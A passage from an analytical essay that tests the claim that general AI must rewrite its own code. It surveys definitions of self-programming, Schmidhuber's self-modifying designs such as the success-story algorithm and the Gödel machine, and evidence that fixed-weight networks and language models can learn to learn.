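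Suppose systems like OpenCog average 100 on an intelligence test. Those that revised their inference process in a certain way average 106, and the process has a criticality of 0.9. The revision then scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, whether the process is implemented in C++ or as a schema. Learning some railway timetables raises the average to 101, and the timetables have a criticality of 0.1, so this scores 0.1. If the system rewrites all the code for its screen colours and gains no intelligence, the change scores 0.

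Calculating either factor requires a measure of intelligence. On a second test, which gives more weight to stored knowledge, the revised inference process might raise the average by only 2 and have a criticality of 0.4, for a score of 0.8. The timetables might raise it by 5 and have a criticality of 0.6, for a score of 3. On this test, the timetables are the clearer case of self-programming, although the system has done the same things. Since researchers disagree about how to measure intelligence, they would also disagree about which systems program themselves.

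The formula also leaves out changes that make a system worse. Goertzel did this deliberately, because he wanted to compare self-programming with learning, and he assumed that learning increases intelligence. This is a serious gap for premise 4, because designers who want to know what their program has become care at least as much about damaging rewrites as about improvements.

Goertzel was unsure whether self-programming was an important idea for general AI. But he noted that a system might develop its own thinking processes that become more important than anything its programmers wrote, and that the programmers might not recognise this. It could happen without any change to the code they wrote.

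### Calculators and universal machines

Commenters on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post argued about what self-modification is. One defined it so broadly that an agent is "implicitly self-modifying" when it merely learns something about its surroundings. Another said one could regard even a calculator as self-modifying, though not in a very relevant way, and someone asked why a calculator shouldn't count.

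One commenter called the universal Turing machine a prime example of self-modification because it takes its rules from its input. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a tape for symbols and a table of rules, which states what to do for each symbol and internal state. Running the machine can change the tape but not the table, just as typing a number into a calculator changes its memory but not its rules. A universal Turing machine can read any other machine's table from its tape and imitate that machine.

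Another commenter objected that the universal machine's own table never changes. The machine could imitate one whose table does change, and the imitated machine would modify itself in a deeper sense. But a fixed machine can also imitate a fixed machine that imitates a changing one, and so on, and the commenter did not see how to formalize the distinction. As with code and data, the answer depends on the level of description.

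A more practical proposal was based on access, and counted an AI as self-modifying if it could effectively make any change to its source code at any time. The commenter who suggested this had heard an argument that any really smart AI must qualify, because being really smart involves making arbitrary calculations, and a system that can do that is not restricted. The reply was that making arbitrary calculations differs from running arbitrary code, because arbitrary code can alter other calculations on the same machine. For example, a script on a web page can calculate anything a computer can, given enough time and memory, but the browser is designed to stop it from changing the browser or the page in the next tab.

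The commenter imagined an AI with a fixed algorithm for thinking, another for making decisions, and a changing database of beliefs. If it came to believe that it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, it could not do so. The commenter conceded that the same restrictions might keep it from being really smart.

This proposal is useful because engineers can apply it by checking which parts of memory a program has permission to write to. But requiring "any change at any time" is too strict, since a program that could rewrite all but one line of itself would not qualify. Restricting access also achieves less if the fixed part is very flexible. An interpreter is a fixed algorithm, but it carries out almost any instructions it finds in its data. If the thinking algorithm worked like an interpreter, changing the beliefs would in effect change the program.

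### Four test cases

Many programs reach the user in an intermediate form that an interpreter can run. While such a program runs, a just-in-time compiler identifies the parts that run most often and translates them into the processor's own instructions. The system is writing new processor code for itself in response to experience, but at the level of the programming language only the speed changes. A system can therefore literally modify its code without learning a new task. Goertzel remarks that "self-modifying code" has mostly referred to simple cases like this, in which the code becomes more efficient but gives the same results. Thórisson and colleagues do not count compiling as self-programming.

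A student who switches from rereading notes to testing herself with flashcards has changed how she learns and will probably learn later subjects faster. Goertzel found that most web pages about "self-programming" concerned people trying to change their own ingrained habits, so in ordinary speech she might well count as self-programming. But she has not changed how her brain cells strengthen their connections, and could not do so by deciding to. A study method that she can write down looks more like Turing's stored orders than like a change to the machine.

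Gradient descent, the standard method by which an optimiser adjusts a network's weights, counts as self-modification only if the system includes the optimiser. Even then, the system changes its weights while its training code stays the same. One could reasonably reserve the term "self-modification" for a network that decides when to run gradient descent on itself and which data to use. In ordinary training, engineers make those decisions.

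OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* described a model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Futurism's *Creation Myth* replied that the model had helped human programmers with some of their tasks, which is not the same as rewriting its own code. Both descriptions fit the facts OpenAI gave. If a company's model went further and wrote all the code that trains its successor, the training code and the successor's weights would be largely the work of an AI, but the model that wrote the code would be unchanged. The company as a whole would be modifying its own product, as software companies have always done.

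In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler treats learning and competence as separable and holds that implementing new capabilities does not require "self modification". The imagined company, for example, gets more capable models by building new ones, and none of them needs to be able to change itself.

### Loose and strict readings

Premise 3 can be read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, a system modifies its code whenever experience changes how it will behave. Premise 3 is then almost trivially true, because every learner modifies its code, but so do Graham's filter and, arguably, a calculator with a memory key. Premise 4 then means that designers cannot know the program of anything that learns, which is false. Graham did not foresee that "ff0000" would become a sign of spam, but he knew how his filter worked and could look up the score of any word.

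On a strict reading, a system modifies its code only if its own operation rewrites the instructions it runs, including those that govern how it learns. This reading makes premise 4 more plausible, since designers who have read the original instructions may no longer know the current ones. But few learners modify their code in this sense. The filter, a frozen language model that picks up a task from examples, the student with her cards, and Wang's NARS, with its built-in inference rules, all learn without doing so. Premise 3 would need a separate argument that general systems must rewrite their own instructions.

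A defender could choose an intermediate reading, perhaps by counting weights as code or by treating self-modification as a matter of degree, as Goertzel did. This is acceptable as long as both premises use the same reading. If weights count as code, for example, the defender still has to explain why a general system could not learn with its weights fixed (premise 3), and show that designers lose track of a network because it changes its own weights, not simply because it has billions of them (premise 4).

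The argument looks strongest when nobody specifies whether "modifies its own code" is meant loosely or strictly. Its defender can then support premise 3 on the loose reading, by pointing out that all learning changes the learner, and premise 4 on the strict reading, by describing a program that rewrites its own instructions until its authors no longer recognise it. The conclusion does not follow, because the phrase changes meaning between the two premises.

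## The case that learning to learn needs self-modifying code

A defender of the argument can avoid this change of meaning by keeping to the strict reading throughout, but then needs a reason why learning to learn should require a system to rewrite its own instructions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, has worked on this since his 1987 diploma thesis. He and his students argue that a learning rule that can never change limits everything the system learns, and they have also offered several designs.

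### Two senses of learning to learn

In *Learning to Learn* (1998), Thrun and Pratt use the wide sense, in which a program learns to learn if its performance on each of a family of tasks improves with experience and also with the number of tasks. The first of these improvements is ordinary learning. Suppose a program needs 100 examples to learn to read its first alphabet, 60 for the second, 45 for the third and 38 for the fourth. It learns to learn in the wide sense, however it works internally. Thrun had earlier tested several methods of this kind on object recognition and found that learners that carried over knowledge from earlier tasks did better with less data. Vilalta and Drissi describe the aim a little more narrowly, as a search for the best learning strategy as the number of tasks grows.

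In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) uses a much stricter sense of learning to learn. He reserves "true metalearning" for systems whose initial learning algorithm is a program in a universal language, one that can express any computation. The language must include instructions that can change the program itself in any computable way. A framework around the program keeps only the useful changes.

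In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, the slides for a 2017 talk, Schmidhuber distinguishes learning to learn from two simpler things. One is transfer learning, in which a network trained on one set of images learns another set faster. The network starts with better weights, but the same rule still adjusts them. The other is tuning a few settings, such as the mutation rate in a program that improves its solutions by random variation and selection.

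In the wide sense, a program learns to learn if it keeps getting better at learning as it takes on more tasks. The alphabet program meets this standard if transfer makes each new alphabet easier to learn than the last. It would not if it needed 100 examples for the first alphabet and 60 for every later one, because the later alphabets would have taught it nothing about learning. A program that tunes one setting over many tasks and keeps learning faster also learns to learn in this sense.

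Premise 2 is that learning to learn means changing one's own rules of learning. This is true by definition if "learning to learn" is used in the strict sense, but false in the wide sense, since better starting weights may be enough. A defender has to show that a general system needs to learn to learn in the strict sense.

### The regress argument

A method from Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, helps to explain the problem. Levin search looks for a program that solves a given problem by trying out many short programs, and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. At first every instruction is equally likely at every position in the program. The adaptive version changes these probabilities after each success. At each position, it applies the first rule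 below to the instruction that the successful program used there, and the second to all the others:

p ← p + γ(1 − p)

p ← (1 − γ)p

With four possible instructions and γ = 0.2, the probability of the successful instruction rises from 0.25 to 0.40, and the probability of each of the other three falls to 0.20. A program of three instructions originally had a probability of 0.25³, or about 0.016. If the next problem has the same solution, that program has a probability of 0.4³ = 0.064, and the search finds it in about a quarter of the time. If the next solution shares only the first two instructions, its probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the search takes about half the time.

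This is learning to learn in the wide sense, at least when the problems are related. But γ stays at 0.2, and the two formulas never change. If 0.2 is too cautious for these problems, the system has no way to detect this.

The designers could add a second procedure that adjusts γ, but it would have settings of its own. A third procedure could adjust those, and so on. In his 1987 thesis, Schmidhuber used genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to breed better genetic programming, and then added further levels above that. Irie and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to have one network program a second, which programs a third. They object that "such a hierarchy has no end", because the network at the top still has fixed weights.

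The regress argument generalises from such cases. However many learners a designer stacks up, each improving the one below, the stack has a top. People chose the top procedure and nothing improves it, so the system remains limited by what those people knew. The proposed solution is to let the learning procedure improve itself, so that there is no separate top.

The boldest conclusion comes from Kirsch (2025), who argues in *Automating AI Research* that an AI that cannot improve itself, including its learning algorithm, never surpasses what its human designers can do and "can thus hardly be considered general". This would support premises 1 and 2 together.

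Kirsch also raises a difficulty for the argument, which is that ordinary meta-learning arguably gains something even if people still have to design the top level. Kirsch's reason is that the top-level procedure can be simple and wasteful as long as the learning algorithm it finds is good and works on many tasks. Natural selection, for example, is slow and has no foresight, but it produced brains that can learn a new face in seconds. So even if people chose the top procedure, it doesn't follow that the system is limited by what they knew.

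### The bootstrap fallacy

The regress argument would matter less if self-improvement always stalled anyway. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines the view that it does. Supporters of this view call the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy".

Their main evidence was fifty years of disappointing results. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area fixed in advance, while more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. The best-known cases were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well and then stopped making progress. Schmidhuber has described Lenat's learner as self-modifying, though dependent on human help, so self-modification was evidently not enough to keep it improving. Hall also cited the neglect of automatic programming, but that evidence is out of date now that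 language models write software.

The sceptics also argued that chimpanzees learn but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and that people do not show runaway self-improvement either. Their other argument was that any learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favours some conclusions over others. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrow what the system can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful would have limited generality.

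Hall replies that the sceptics are mostly generalising from brains and programs that fall below some critical level. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and by the sceptics' reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall's preferred example is science, where a single researcher may get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but a community can try many sets and eventually find one that fits. There seems to be no limit to what science can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a whole community of scientists. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, though it would probably take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists and would happen more slowly than some people fear.

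The example shows only that nobody has yet found a ceiling, not that there is none. It also gives little support to the case for self-modifying code. A physicist today has much the same kind of brain as Isaac Newton had, but can use instruments, theories and methods, including methods of inference such as statistics, that people have since developed, written down and taught to one another. This is closer to Turing's machine, which stores new orders about how to reason, than to a machine that rewrites the part that carries out orders. Calling the methods of science the community's code would mean counting a notebook of good advice as code too.

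### The success-story algorithm

A system that can rewrite its own learning rules can also ruin them. Schmidhuber's designs differ mainly in how they guard against this. The success-story algorithm, from 1994, keeps records and undoes changes that have not helped.

The system has a policy, a set of numbers that gives the probability of each next instruction. Some instructions act on the world, for example by moving a robot. Others change the policy, including the probabilities of the policy-changing instructions themselves. A learning algorithm is then just a sequence of instructions that the policy produces, so the system has no built-in distinction between learning, learning to learn, and any higher level.

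Before each change, the system saves the old numbers on a stack, a store from which it always removes the newest item first. From time to time it also runs a check, which works as follows:

1. If the stack has no tag, the system adds one that records the current time and the total reward so far. The check is then over.
2. Otherwise, it works out the reward per step since the newest tag, and compares this with the reward per step since the tag below it. If there is no tag below, it uses the whole of its life so far.
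3. If the first figure is higher, it keeps its changes and adds a new tag, which ends the check.
4. If not, it restores the numbers it saved after the newest tag, removes that tag, and starts again from step 1.

Suppose a system makes three changes, called A, B and C, each just after a check.

| Time | Total reward | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | No tag yet | Add a tag at 100, then make change A |
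| 200 | 30 | Since 100: 20/100 = 0.20. Since birth: 30/200 = 0.15 | Keep A, add a tag at 200, then make change B |
| 300 | 45 | Since 200: 15/100 = 0.15. Since 100: 35/200 = 0.175 | Undo B and remove the tag at 200 |
| 300 | 45 | Since 100: 35/200 = 0.175. Since birth: 45/300 = 0.15 | Keep A, add a tag at 300, then make change C |
| 500 | 47 | Since 300: 2/200 = 0.01. Since 100: 37/400 = 0.0925 | Undo C and remove the tag at 300 |
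| 500 | 47 | Since 100: 37/400 = 0.0925. Since birth: 47/500 = 0.094 | Undo A, remove the tag at 100 and add one at 500 |

By design, the algorithm judges each change by all the reward since it was made, including reward that came after later changes. An early change therefore gets credit for making later learning more effective. The drawback is that it also shares the blame for a later period of low reward, whether another change caused it or the world became harder. This is why the last row may seem unfair to A, which was doing well until C was made. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the system has only one experience from which to judge each change, because its single run is never restarted.

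The algorithm guarantees only that, after every check, reward has come faster since each surviving change than it did before. It does not guarantee that the system will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed, and a system that never changes itself meets the criterion trivially. In a random world, no permanent change would be justified.

The system can learn when to run its checks. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, adds that it can also learn to delay judging a change until its reward statistics are reliable. In one experiment from 1997, two learners shared a world with two doors and two keys. The first to reach a goal in the southeast received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. Through self-modification alone, they cut the steps per trial from 300,000 to 5,000. This shows that self-modification can work in environments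 where Schmidhuber and colleagues say the standard methods of the time failed. It does not show that every learner with fixed rules would fail there.

### The self-referential weight matrix

In 1993 Schmidhuber published a neural network that can read and change its own weights. The network is recurrent, meaning its activity at one step feeds into the next. Besides its ordinary inputs, it receives a signal about its errors or rewards. Some extra outputs select a weight to read, and its value arrives as an input at the next step. Others select a weight to change and determine by how much.

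The network selects a weight by outputting its number in binary. A network of 1,000 units that all connect to one another has a million weights, but 20 outputs are enough to address any of them. The network can therefore change any of its weights, including those that determine which weights it changes and how. In principle, it could run any computable learning algorithm on itself.

Ordinary training sets the starting weights. The network begins each training episode with these weights and changes them as it goes. The training procedure then adjusts the starting weights so that the network's own changes are more useful next time. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, a 2023 paper that uses a modern version of the design, says that the initial weights encode the "seed self-modification algorithm".

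Irie and colleagues built that modern version, which changes a whole pattern of weights at each step instead of one weight at a time. They compared it with DeltaNet, in which a slow part with fixed weights keeps reprogramming a fast part. If the regress argument matters in practice, DeltaNet should do worse, because its slow part can't change after training.

The self-modifying network and DeltaNet were both right 47.0% of the time when sorting photographs into five new categories after one example of each. With five examples of each, DeltaNet was ahead by 62.7% to 61.4%. The self-modifying network did better when a stream of handwritten characters suddenly changed to photographs, scoring 53.3% on the photographs against DeltaNet's 50.4%.

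Irie and colleagues also trained networks on six video games at once and tested them on new levels. The self-modifying network scored 20.0, a copy with self-modification switched off scored 15.3, and DeltaNet scored 18.6. Scores varied by nearly 2 points between runs and sets of levels, so the 1.4-point lead over DeltaNet is small. Changing some weights during play clearly helped, but making every weight changeable added little. The tasks were fairly simple, however, and Irie and colleagues had not designed them to measure self-improvement.

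### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm tries a change and then judges it. By contrast, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts. One deals with the world by some ordinary method, which need not be good. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the whole program. It starts from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof, which describe:

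- how the hardware carries out each instruction
- the initial program, including the proof searcher itself
- whatever the designers know about the environment
- the utility function, which measures success, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher systematically generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof of one kind of statement:

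utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the program as it is

When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the machine will run for 10,000 steps, and pressing a lever earns one unit of reward per step. Its initial method uses the first 4,000 steps for preparations that earn nothing, so it can earn at most 6,000. If the proof searcher quickly finds a rewrite that takes 10 steps and makes the machine press the lever from then on, the machine can earn nearly 10,000. The proof that this rewrite earns more is short, and the machine switches to it. It might even delete the proof searcher, since further searching would only take time away from pressing the lever.

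The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of leaving the program as it is and continuing to search, which includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Proving the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. The proof must also account for how the rewrite will affect all later rewrites. This is why Schmidhuber says that the levels of learning, learning to learn and so on collapse into one.

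The machine can also replace its axioms or its utility function, but only if it proves that the new ones are better by the old ones' standards. It therefore cannot adopt a goal just because that goal is easier to achieve.

The proof requirement rules out every improvement that the machine cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to prove that some good rewrites are improvements, however long it runs. Other rewrites may have proofs that are too long to find in time. Kirsch notes that such proofs are hard to find in practice, especially for neural networks. The later Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code, uses tests instead of proofs.

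### What stays fixed

All of these designs give a system a lot of control over how it learns, but each has some part that the system cannot change. The last row shows the system by Kirsch and Schmidhuber that gives more computing time to networks that perform better.

| Design | What the system can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm | Its policy, including how it changes the policy, and the timing of checks | The undo rule and the basic instructions |
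| Self-referential weight matrix | All the weights of the self-referential part | The architecture, the mechanism that applies changes, and the training procedure behind the starting weights |
| Gödel machine | All its software | The basic operations of the hardware, and the initial axioms and proof searcher until they approve a replacement |
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system | All the weights of its networks | The architecture and the rule for sharing out computing time |

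The Gödel machine takes self-modification furthest. Schmidhuber writes that it has no unmodifiable software, and that it might even spend ten years of a hundred-year life building itself faster hardware. But the first rewrite needs a proof from the initial axioms, and each later rewrite needs a proof from a program that an earlier one approved. The designers' choices can all be replaced, but only through a series of approvals that begins with those choices. If the designers got an axiom about the environment wrong, the machine may "prove" that a harmful change is useful.

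Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to remove as much human design as possible. Their networks start with random weights, and no training procedure adjusts them. On a task with two levers, only one of which gave a reward, the system found a network that always chose the right lever after about 40 rounds. Random changes to the weights, with the same selection rule, did equally well. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than random changes, which suggests that selection had favoured networks that were better at modifying themselves as well as at balancing the pole.

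They concede that the architecture is still hard-coded. They also leave open whether their selection rule is itself a meta-optimiser, the kind of designed procedure for improving learners that they had set out to eliminate. Kirsch later called this a question of semantics, because the rule only selects among changes that the networks have made to themselves. It matters for the regress argument, though, because the rule determines which networks continue, people chose it, and nothing in the system can revise it. If average reward poorly predicted which networks would improve most in the long run, the system could not choose another rule. Kirsch also reports that the system settled on a fixed solution instead of improving indefinitely, as one would expect on such simple tasks.

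### Limits and necessity

The regress argument does show that a system cannot correct a mistake in a rule it cannot change, and such a mistake may worsen its performance on every task. Designers who do not know what tasks a system will face therefore have good reason to make as few rules unchangeable as possible and to keep those rules simple. Kirsch gives this as the reason for using such a simple selection rule, since a more elaborate one would build in assumptions that the system could never undo.

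This does not show that a system with fixed learning code cannot learn to learn. Every design in the table has a fixed part, so if a fixed part ruled a system out, Schmidhuber's own systems would be ruled out too. A defender could exempt fixed parts that do not restrict what the system can compute, but that would also exempt a fixed interpreter that runs programs stored as data, and a neural network with fixed weights and enough memory. Kirsch and Schmidhuber themselves show that such a network can imitate any self-modifying network.

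They still see a need for self-modification when no outside procedure sets the weights, because a weight that the network cannot change would then never get a useful value. But they allow in a footnote that fixed random values might work if the rest of the network can modify itself enough. Most AI systems have a training procedure that sets their weights, so this reason does not apply to them.

A fixed rule can also find things its author didn't know. Graham's fixed word counts found "ff0000" without his help, and a fixed search through programs can likewise find a learning method that its designers would never have thought of. A fixed rule may still make the search slow. Marcus Hutter's procedure, for example, can solve any well-defined problem but may take an enormous time to get going. This is a serious practical limit on speed, but it doesn't limit what the system can eventually learn.

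Kirsch's claim about generality sets a standard that people do not meet. People cannot redesign how their brains learn, yet many definitions of general intelligence take people as the model. Kirsch could reply that humanity keeps improving its methods of learning through research, but it has done so without redesigning the brain. For the regress argument to establish necessity, a defender would have to name something that a general system must be able to learn and show that no system with fixed learning code could learn it.

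## Learning to learn with fixed code and fixed weights

A single system that gets better at learning while its code and weights stay the same would be a counterexample to premise 2, whatever a general system turns out to need. It would show that learning to learn does not require changing the code or the weights.

### A program with two numbers

The smallest example is a program that anyone can run by hand. It has to learn a rule of the form y = wx from examples, and it keeps two numbers in memory: w, its current estimate, and s, its step size. After each example it makes one change:

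w ← w + s × (y − wx)

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between the right answer and the program's answer. Suppose the right rule is y = 2x, every example has x = 1, and w starts at 0. With s = 0.5, each update removes half of the remaining error, so w becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. With s = 1, w reaches 2 after one example. When x is 1, this update is the same as the delta rule of 1960. Some modern networks still use that rule internally, as Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*.

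The program now works through a series of tasks, each ten examples long, and resets w to 0 at the start of each. Between tasks, a fixed rule compares the first two errors of the task just finished. If they have the same sign, the steps were too small, and the rule adds 0.25 to s. If they have opposite signs, w overshot, and the rule subtracts 0.25 from s. If the second error is zero, the rule doesn't change s.

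| Task | s | w after each update | Updates until w is within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.94 | 5 |
| y = 3x | 0.75 | 2.25, 2.81, 2.95 | 3 |
| y = −4x | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The program learns the third task five times as fast as the first, without any change to its instructions. Since w starts each task at 0, the gain does not come from a better starting guess.

The program can also recover if the tasks change. Suppose every example now has x = 2 and the correct formula is again y = 2x. With s = 1, w jumps back and forth between 0 and 4, and the program doesn't learn the task. The rule for adjusting s then lowers it to 0.75 for the next such task, which takes five updates, and to 0.5 for the one after that, which takes one.

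This is learning to learn in the wide sense, but not in Schmidhuber's strict sense, because nothing in the program can change the 0.25. If the best step size were 0.6, s would alternate between 0.5 and 0.75 forever. This is a small example of the problem the regress argument describes, though here the fixed figure adds only an extra update or two.

A defender of premise 2 could answer that s is one of the program's rules of learning, so the program did change its rules. This is a fair description, but it creates a problem for premise 3, because if a rule of learning can be a number in memory, a system can change it without changing its code.

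### Turning weights into signals

Neural networks seem a harder case because they usually learn by changing their weights. But the idea that they can learn with fixed weights is as old as the field. According to Irie and Gershman, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested in 1943 that loops in a network could replace connections whose strength changes.

Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights, including most of those in use at the time. As an example, they converted a network that learned by backpropagation into one with fixed weights. (Backpropagation is the usual method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error.) They concluded that a system may learn without any change in the strength of its connections.

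Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, state the theorem more plainly, though they date it to a 1991 follow-up paper. For any network that learns by changing its weights, an equivalent network can learn all the same things with its weights fixed. The equivalent network has to be recurrent, even if the original was not, because it needs somewhere to keep what it has learned.

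Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, illustrate the conversion for a single connection, leaving out some details of timing:

1. Start with a connection of weight W and the algorithm that updates it. The algorithm works out the new W from the old W, the error and the signals at the two ends of the connection.
2. Replace the algorithm with a recurrent network that does the same calculation. The old W now circulates in this network as a signal, because the next update will need it.
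3. Replace the connection with a unit that multiplies the incoming signal by the circulating W.
4. If the network may contain only ordinary units, replace the multiplying unit with a small group of them that does the same job.

The program with two numbers is easy to build as a network with fixed weights. One unit multiplies x by the circulating signal w, and a second subtracts the result from y to get the error. A third unit holds w. It feeds its value back to itself through a connection of weight 1 and receives the error through a connection of weight 0.5. The circulating signal goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, as before. By the end the network outputs almost 2x, although none of its connections has a weight of 2 and none has changed. If s also needs to vary, it can circulate in its own loop.

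The second step relies on universal approximation, the result that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as desired. The theorem proves that such a network exists, but it doesn't give the weights or guarantee that the network is small. Younger and Redd report that one group of ordinary units for multiplying two signals used 13 neurons and 30 connections.

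They accepted the extra size because they were working on computers that calculate with laser light, in which the weights are grey levels on a screen that dims each beam. Changing the screen takes milliseconds, while a signal passes through in nanoseconds. If all the learning happens in the light, the fixed weights could be printed on 35 mm film. On a test bench that did the multiplications with light and the rest in software, one such network learned simple logical functions in about 21 steps. Another learned the weight of a single simulated neuron in about 13 steps, a number similar to that for ordinary backpropagation.

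### Networks that discover a way of learning

Converting a known algorithm by hand is laborious, so Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell wanted to find one through training instead. They reasoned that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very bad one, and that adjusting its weights by gradient descent over many different tasks should make it better.

The simplest experiment in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, used the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs as tasks. These include AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one input is true). The network received 256 random examples of one function, then 256 of another, and so on. Each example consisted of the two inputs and the correct answer to the previous example. The current answer was left out because the network could have copied it straight to its output. The network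 also got no signal when the function changed, so it had to adjust using its own errors.

After 800 passes through the training data, the researchers tested the network on new sequences. The error jumped each time the function changed, then fell as the network learned the new function in about 10 steps. This is close to the best possible, since random examples take more than eight steps on average to show all four combinations of two inputs.

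The researchers then tried functions with continuous values. The hardest were quadratics in two variables, which have six coefficients. A network with 5,373 weights learned a new quadratic after about 35 examples, although the abstract of one of the two papers gives 30. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no other step-by-step learning method that did as well. The network's method was still not optimal, because someone who knew that the function was quadratic could solve for the coefficients from six suitable examples.

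Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded in these experiments. Its memory cells contain loops of weight 1, like the loop that holds w above, and gates that control what enters them. Two older types of recurrent network failed even on the 14 easier Boolean functions. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training does not always find them.

The memory cells contained some recognisable methods. For the Boolean functions, the network had developed a binary code in which four neurons indicated which of the 16 functions it was learning. For a family of functions with three parameters, it stored three continuous values. The network for quadratics also produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. Younger and colleagues believe it used this signal to give early errors more influence, which would speed up learning. If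 so, training had produced something like a step size that starts large and falls.

Two later papers extend this work. The networks in the 2001 experiments received corrective feedback throughout, but *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019) describes fixed-weight networks that learn a new pattern of activity by imitation and keep producing it after the teaching signal stops. *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) proves that such networks can adapt to signals with noise and unknown parameters.

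A more serious worry is that these networks may learn only tasks like those in their training. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) suggests that this is because training can easily fill a network's many weights with solutions to particular tasks instead of a general method. A recurrent network with 1,000 units has up to a million weights to encode its learning algorithm, but only about 1,000 signals to store what it learns.

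They reversed the proportions by building a large network out of many tiny LSTMs that all share the same weights. About 2,400 numbers, fixed after training, encoded the learning algorithm, and about 257,200 changing ones held what the network learned. They first trained the 2,400 numbers to imitate backpropagation on pictures of handwritten digits. The network could then learn to classify digits and pictures of clothes just by running. In other experiments, training found new algorithms that worked on kinds of pictures outside the training data and often learned faster than gradient descent.

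### Language models that learn from their input

Researchers later trained recurrent networks in much the same way on tasks with rewards, and called this meta-reinforcement learning. The network received its latest reward as an input, and its weights encoded how to respond. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could pick up tasks from a few examples in its input. In this process, called in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the model learns through changes in its working state.

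Irie and Gershman do not find this mysterious. A language model predicts the next word, receives the correct one, then predicts again. The 2001 networks also received each correct answer one step late. Internet text also contains a huge variety of tasks, such as lists, translations and tables, in which earlier entries help predict later ones.

However, a frozen model that learns from its input is not necessarily learning to learn. In the 2001 experiments, the network got better at learning only while gradient descent was changing its weights. Once the weights were frozen, it learned each new function quickly, but presumably learned the hundredth no faster than the first. Those experiments show that learning needs no change of weights. Showing the same for learning to learn would require a frozen network that becomes a better learner from one task to the next.

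In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could learn to learn within a single input. They gave it five tasks in a row, each with five examples of a straight-line function, and asked for a prediction at each point. GPT-3 at first expected lines that were positive and rising, so the researchers chose lines that were negative and falling. Its errors shrank within each task and from one task to the next. After two tasks it expected falling lines, and after three it expected them to start near the right height.

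In another experiment, GPT-3 played two slot machines in each of five imaginary casinos. Before the first casino, it expected an average payout of about 545 points. By the end it expected about 6, and the true average was 0. In the first casino it did worse than the simple strategy of always choosing the machine that looked best so far. After four casinos it did about as well. It had also begun to choose the better machine more consistently, so its strategy had changed as well as its expectations.

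This is learning to learn in the wide sense, with code and weights both fixed. The tasks were few, simple and very similar, and much of the improvement came from better expectations, but the wide sense does not exclude such cases.

Learning to learn with fixed code and weights does not always work well. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) describes an attempt to learn an instruction that would help a frozen model adapt to new users. On one reading of the results, the instruction added little to what the model already did when shown examples from the user.

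### How the learning works inside

Researchers disagree about what a language model does when it learns from its input. Some think it carries out something like gradient descent. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues that shows a simplified network can do this. The network's fixed weights are chosen so that it adds each example's error, multiplied by the example's input, to a running total in its working state. The total then acts as the weight of a linear rule. If the total starts at zero and the only example is x = 1, y = 2, the total becomes 2, the same result the program with two numbers reaches when s = 1. The construction doesn't show that large language models actually learn this way.

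Another view focuses on induction heads, parts of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Crosbie and Shutova found in 2025 that disabling the strongest of these heads made models considerably worse at learning from examples.

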